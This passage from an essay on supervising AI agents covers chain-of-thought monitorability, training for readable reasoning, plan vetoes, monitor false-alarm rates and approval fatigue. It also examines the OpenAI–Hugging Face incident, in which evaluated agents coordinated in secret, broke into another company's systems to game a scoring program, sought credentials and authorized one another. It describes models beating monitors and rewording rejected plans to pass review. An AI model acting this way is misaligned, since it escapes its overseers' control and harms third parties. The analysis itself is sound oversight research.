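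Looping increases what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call opaque serial depth, so it reduces the model's need to reason in text. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Several experts Kahn quotes worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might loop their models much more.

The remedy depends on which cause is at work. Looping changes what a model can do without writing, so a heavily looped planner would still be able to decide on 64 iron silently, however much a developer rewarded candid reasoning. Training on rewards changes what a model tends to write, given what it's able to do. Changing the rewards or training the model further may reverse that.

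OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning, and fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning. The best evidence it gives is that control increased during reinforcement learning, which it had not seen with previous models. A model's architecture normally stays the same during that stage, so the architecture alone can't explain the increase, though it could have made the skill easier to learn. Training the same model with and without looping would be a cleaner test, but OpenAI has published no such comparison.

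Another cause, better pretraining (the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text), fits neither description well. Pachocki lists it as one of three reasons OpenAI can rely less on reading models' reasoning, along with the mixing of reasoning with supervised communication and models' growing skill at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining makes a model more capable before it writes any reasoning. If this turns out to be the main cause, monitorability will tend to fall as models improve, even if the developer never grades plans or loops layers. OpenAI found that models' control over their reasoning rises with their ability to work without it, but this is a correlation, and the company says it is still investigating.

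### Training a model to be readable

Training can also push the other way. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, from which the model that learned to get past a monitor comes, is mainly about repairing such models. Anwar and colleagues train a model so that its reasoning says as much as possible about its output. If X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output, they maximize the conditional mutual information

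I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z),

where H measures uncertainty. The first term is how unsure a reader would be about the output after seeing only the prompt. The second is how unsure the reader would still be after seeing the reasoning too. The difference is what the reasoning tells the reader.

To estimate this, they sample several chains of thought for the same prompt, each with its output. They then ask how much more likely an output is after its own reasoning than after the average chain in the group. Leaving out an adjustment for the output's length, the score for attempt i is

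score = log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log [average over k of p(oᵢ | x, zₖ)].

Suppose a group contains two attempts at making a pickaxe. In one chain of thought, the agent concludes that 3 iron is enough. In the other, it decides to fill a stack, then issues the command to mine 64. If that command has a probability of 0.9 after the reasoning that led to it and 0.1 after the other chain, the average is 0.5 and the score is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If both chains contain only "gather materials", the command is equally likely after either, and the score is zero. Training on this score favours reasoning that distinguishes 3 from 64.

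The method also caps the scores of the most informative quarter of the chains, so training concentrates on the rest. It penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. Without this penalty, a model could raise its score by inventing a private code in which "basic supplies" means 64 iron. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model can't learn to get around a particular one.

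Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways.

| Model | What had damaged its reasoning | Result of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Training for brevity | Recovered 56.3% of the lost rating on one set of science questions, and 23.6% on competition mathematics |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Training against a monitor | A monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining false solutions, up from 1.4% |
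| GPT-OSS-120B as a customer-support agent | Training on documents about monitoring | A monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining deceptive replies, up from 39.5% |

The paper's claim that the method recovers most or all of the lost monitorability is fair for the customer-support agent, but overstated for competition mathematics and for the programming model, most of whose false solutions still went unnoticed. The brevity result is better than it looks, because the repaired model kept about 80% of the reduction in length on the science questions.

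The training changed what the models did as well as what they wrote. False solutions fell from 86.3% of the programming model's attempts to 26.6%, mainly because the model switched to reasoning that led to correct programs. The customer-support agent's denials of product defects fell from 55.6% to 24.5%. These improvements are welcome, but they make the method harder to use for diagnosis, because a hoarding agent could go through the same training and then gather modestly without ever revealing what it had been hiding.

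Researchers had deliberately damaged all three models. In a separate test on undamaged models, the method also made it easier to predict from the reasoning whether an answer would be unsafe. One monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2% on one set of harmful requests. Anwar and colleagues have not tested the method on failures that arose naturally in stronger agents, or shown that the improvement would survive further training, such as another round of rewards for gathering resources.

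A mutual-information objective rewards reasoning that predicts the output, and a false reason can predict it as well as a true one. For example, "Mine 64 iron for the team's armour" makes the command to mine 64 very likely, so it would score highly even if the agent would have mined the same amount without a team. The method could make it easier for an overseer to read and cap the planned amounts without making the stated reasons more trustworthy.

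## Whether an overseer can veto a plan in time

A readable plan lets an overseer stop excessive gathering only if the agent waits for an answer before it acts. For an agent making an iron pickaxe, a full veto procedure might go like this:

1. The agent writes its plan, and the program that runs the agent holds back every gathering command.
2. The overseer compares the planned amounts with the requirement list and the agent's existing stock.
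3. The overseer approves the plan, or rejects it with a reason, such as "64 iron is too much, take at most 7".
4. After a rejection, the agent revises the plan and the overseer reads the whole new version, since a change to one step can alter others.
5. After an approval, the program releases the commands and watches for departures from the plan, with a ledger cap as a fallback.

The hold in step 1 matters most because, without it, a slow overseer may read about the 64 iron only after the agent has mined it. With the hold, a slow overseer only delays the pickaxe.

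### A plan preview for Minecraft players

*MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Minecraft agent that shows players a short plan before it acts. When a player makes a request in the game's chat, a language model divides it into three to five subtasks, and the chat displays a one-line preview. In one example, a player asks for 20 oak logs, and the plan is to find trees, walk to the nearest one, harvest until the count reaches 20, and return. The player can check both the amount and the stopping point in this plan.

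The agent can ask one question to fill in a missing detail. In the oak example, it plans to search within 100 blocks and asks whether the player knows of any oak trees nearby. The player replies "within 10 blocks", and the agent reduces the search radius to 10. The model then writes a JavaScript program, a reviewing component checks the code for mistakes, and the agent runs it. If a subtask fails, the player chooses whether to retry with a changed detail, go back a step or pause.

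Seeing the plan gives players a chance to object, but the design requires explicit confirmation only for destructive operations, and Mohan Doss and colleagues list mining among the agent's ordinary actions. A player who disliked a plan to harvest 64 logs might therefore have to object while the agent was already walking to the trees. The agent's clarifying question wouldn't help much either, because it covers details the agent lacks, and an agent that had settled on 64 logs would have no reason to ask about the number.

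The agent also stores the player's answers and reuses them in similar tasks. Reusing a search radius is harmless, but an overseer who approved 64 logs for a large house wouldn't want the agent to use that number for a shed. Approved amounts should expire when the task ends.

Eight experienced players tried the system with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as the planner. It failed at 71 of 216 subtasks, or about 33%. Some failures involved the amounts of resources. In one case, the agent reported that it needed "NaN cobblestone". NaN is what a program returns when a calculation doesn't produce a number, so an overseer couldn't check that amount against a requirement list. The trial recorded failures and players' impressions, so it shows that people can work with plan previews, but not that previews prevent excessive resource gathering.

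### An agent too fast for its players

In *Detecting AI Agent Failure Modes in Simulations*, Andrzejewski describes a Minecraft agent that nobody could supervise by watching. Andrzejewski and a teammate built it at a hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organization. They told the agent to produce as many diamonds as possible inside an area 100 blocks long, 100 wide and 320 high, and to leave everything outside alone. Instead of mining, the agent used a game command that fills a box with any chosen block, up to 32,768 blocks at a time, so it needed at least 98 commands to fill the area.

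After each set of commands, the program prompted the agent to continue. The agent's input began with the original instruction, followed by its last ten actions. For the first five to ten actions, the agent placed only diamond blocks. In several trials, it began placing diamond ore as well at about action 14. At action 22 it placed gold ore, and over the next 20 actions it built something like a castle of gold, glass and other materials. Andrzejewski suspects that one unusual word choice, such as "ore" for "block", stayed in the recent history and made further departures more likely.

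Players could talk to the agent while it worked, but by the time they noticed a problem, it had started another subtask. The team therefore added a second language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with no memory of earlier checks. It periodically read the agent's actions and restated the goal if the agent had strayed. None of the five initial runs had filled the area with diamond, but all five final runs did so without touching the surroundings.

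If five of the ten runs would have succeeded regardless of the reviewer, the chance that they would be exactly the five with a reviewer is 1 in 252, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the team also rewrote the agent's instructions during the project, so the reviewer may not be the only cause. Andrzejewski writes that the reviewer eliminated the drift completely, but later writes that it struggled to recognize subtle drift. Both could be true if it overlooked the first diamond ore and caught the gold.

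The reviewer read the agent's actions rather than its plans and corrected them afterwards, so it did not veto anything. Correction was enough here because the agent could fill over a misplaced block with a diamond one, but it would not be enough for an agent that spends money. The experiment also shows a limit of approving a plan only once, at the start. "Fill the area with diamond blocks" was a good plan, but an overseer who approved it and then stopped watching would have missed everything from action 14 onwards. Approving every command would have caught the ore, but it would have taken at least 98 decisions for one task.

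### False alarms among 10,000 plans

A second model can read plans as fast as agents write them, but as with METR's detector, many of its alarms will be false if excessive plans are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 plans are excessive. A model that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,990 raises 9 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 23 is correct.

In general,

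share of alarms that are real = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the share of plans that are excessive, s is the share of those that the reader catches, and f is the share of harmless plans that it wrongly flags. When b is this small, f has far more influence on the result than s.

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a second model decides whether the agent's actions can go ahead without the user's approval. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, this system wrongly flagged 0.4% of real traffic and missed 17% of real overeager actions. For comparison, the last row of the table applies these rates to the 10,000 plans, though they were measured on actions and a reader of plans might do better or worse.

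| Reader | Excessive plans caught | Harmless plans flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 2% | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| Catches 83%, wrongly flags 0.4% | 8 | 40 | 17% |

Catching every bad plan would barely change the share of alarms that are real, but cutting false flags to a tenth would raise it from 4% to 31%. For gathering, the easiest way to cut false flags is probably to have ordinary software do the subtraction and the language model judge only purpose and source. Software won't misread 3 iron as 64, though it will raise false alarms if the requirement list is wrong.

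The overseer also has to decide what happens when an alarm goes off. If each alarm blocks the plan automatically, the reader in the first row stops 200 harmless tasks to prevent 9 bad ones. That may be acceptable if the agent can ask again but unacceptable if the tasks are urgent. If a person instead spends five minutes checking each alarm, the 209 alarms take more than 17 hours, about 96% of it spent on harmless plans. Having the person read all 10,000 plans at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours.

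### Approval as a habit

People who mostly see harmless requests tend to stop reading them. By default, Claude Code used to ask users before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who approve many requests pay less and less attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

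That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of the plans in the example above. To find out whether people are reading, someone has to slip in a request they should refuse and see whether they approve it.

Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers. According to a blog summary by the software company Hyrax, 143 of the testers (13.6%) caught a dangerous command, while auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. Someone working through 209 alarms in one sitting would reach the fiftieth less than a quarter of the way through. The gap between people and the reviewer is large, even though Anthropic used the comparison to support making auto mode the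 default and paid testers may care less than people protecting their own files.

Hyrax also reports, again from Anthropic's data, that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. The same users refuse only 3% of individual prompts, and Hyrax infers that programmers read plans carefully but click through prompts by reflex. The 39% rate is the most encouraging figure for vetoing plans that gather too many resources. Users have more reason to read a plan because it arrives once per task and covers decisions they care about.

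But the 39% doesn't show how many users rejected a plan for taking too much access, because a programmer can also reject a plan for using the wrong database or leaving out a feature. A player might send back a plan for a house because of the roof without looking at the amount of wood. To test whether reviewers notice excess, an overseer could occasionally insert a plan that uses a known excess of resources. Anthropic's testers were unknowingly given a similar test with commands.

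Together, the figures support asking people to decide on a few whole plans and leaving individual commands to software. For example, a person approves "mine 4 iron from the unclaimed cave", and the software refuses a command to mine a fifth. This also keeps the number of requests low, which matters because each extra request makes the person less likely to read the next one properly.

### When a rejected plan comes back

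An agent whose plan is rejected will usually submit another, and the overseer normally wants it to. Suppose the overseer rejects "mine 64 iron" as too much. The agent might return with "mine 7 iron", which solves the problem, or with "collect iron for the build", which only removes the number the overseer objected to. The second can happen without any scheming, because a language model that reads its rejected plan and the reason will write something different, and some of the new versions will describe the same aim in milder terms.

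Repeated attempts then favour whichever wording gets through. If a reader catches 90% of excessive plans and has an independent chance of catching each new version, the probability that at least one version passes after n attempts is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting an excessive plan past the overseer, the chance that at least one gets through is 10% after one attempt, 41% after five and 65% after ten. Real attempts aren't independent. An overseer that compares amounts with the requirement list will reject every version that includes the excessive amount, however politely the agent words it. But an agent that learns from each rejection what to leave out may get through sooner than these figures suggest.

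Even if nobody trains the planner on the overseer's decisions, only plans whose wording the overseer accepts reach the executor. If the agent stored approved plans for reuse, as Ghost in the Minecraft does with successful actions, it would also begin its next task with wording that had already passed. The agent would seem restrained to anyone who later studied only the approved plans.

An overseer can prevent much of this by applying a rejection to the whole task rather than to one version of the plan. Once the overseer has capped iron at 7, the cap covers every later version, and a version that gives no amount fails automatically. The overseer should also see the rejected versions next to the new one, since "collect iron for the build" looks much worse beside "mine 64 iron" than alone.

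Limiting the number of attempts also helps. With two attempts instead of ten, the chance of getting past the reader in the example falls from 65% to 19%. Claude Code has a similar safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, if the agent persists with actions that the reviewer keeps blocking, the system eventually asks the user. The user is a fresh reader, but asking them also gives the agent one more chance at approval, from a person who may be in the habit of clicking "yes".

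### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether agents can exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. Many of the tasks may be impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

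OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could get a passing score on tasks they couldn't do. Hugging Face's computers and passwords were a means to that end.

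The investigators had AI agents label the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
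| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The third row is the closest to hoarding. About two-thirds of these agents wrote that they wanted computers or credentials that would be useful to the group, beyond any specific item their task required. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) similarly describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and went after access, information and credentials that might help the collective. This is like the player who mines iron because it is always useful, except that the agents had no right to the resources they sought. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels in detail, so the exact counts are less reliable than the overall pattern.

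The agents often acknowledged the limits they were crossing. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Someone reading that as the agent wrote it would have known what the agent intended and had a reason to stop it.

#### Who could have stopped it, and when

Nobody was reading the chains of thought during these evaluations. OpenAI had monitors for them but did not run them. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is worded identically in OpenAI's technical report on the incident and in the public summary.

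The timeline makes the claim plausible. Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the agents' main message board to about 23:00 on 8 July, and the first successful theft of data from a Hugging Face server to about 04:40 on 11 July, so a monitor had almost 54 hours in which it could have raised an alarm. But the claim is about a system that OpenAI expanded after the incident, and OpenAI reviewed past runs with monitors it had tuned, with hindsight, to the kinds of behaviour involved. Checking the claim was outside the scope of the independent investigation. The claim also means little without a false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged everything would have flagged this incident too.

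A warning helps only if it reaches someone who can stop the agents. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but OpenAI let the evaluation run, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. When the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the people leading the response didn't know about the board. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages. Testing then resumed, and the agents had a new board within days.

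OpenAI has since changed what happens after an alarm. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rightly makes pausing the default when staff are uncertain. OpenAI is also working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody responds. A 30-minute limit would have been early enough in July, but a Minecraft agent could reach an iron deposit before then.

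Reviewing actions before they run comes closer to a veto. OpenAI offers such a review in Codex, its programming agent, where a second model examines actions that need special permissions and can block them or ask the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

The agents could veto one another's plans, but this worked only when the agent proposing a plan waited for replies. One agent considered emailing the owner of a dataset to request access and asked the others for consent or a veto. Another refused on ethical grounds, and the first dropped the idea. In another case, an agent announced a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. An overseer given so little time has no real veto, even though the agent has disclosed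 its plan.

An agent that had hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems received a "GO" message from another agent, with a six-minute deadline, and treated it as authorization. A program that holds an agent's commands for approval should therefore accept that approval only through a channel that other agents can't write to.

#### What it took to read the records

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that monitoring offers little practical protection at this scale, because being able to detect misconduct in one record is different from raising useful alarms across millions. Base rates support him up to a point, since even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce 4,000 alarms in a million harmless runs. But 700 agents joining one attack would also produce a cluster of alarms about the same target, which is easier to notice than a single plan to gather excessive resources.

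After the event, Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, along with the message board. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, over six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI supplied the credits free. A live monitor should cost far less, since it would read each run once to answer a narrower question than the investigators, who were reconstructing who did what and why. Still, the expense of reading full transcripts is a reason for an overseer to prefer checking a one-page plan over a finished run.

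The investigators could read only a small part of the material, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may be too charitable. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. An overseer who uses one model both to write resource-gathering plans and to review them takes a similar risk.

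The investigation also covered only 26 June to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published account, but the investigators state that they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They believe they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board for the main week. Some transcripts also contained false entries that agents had created.
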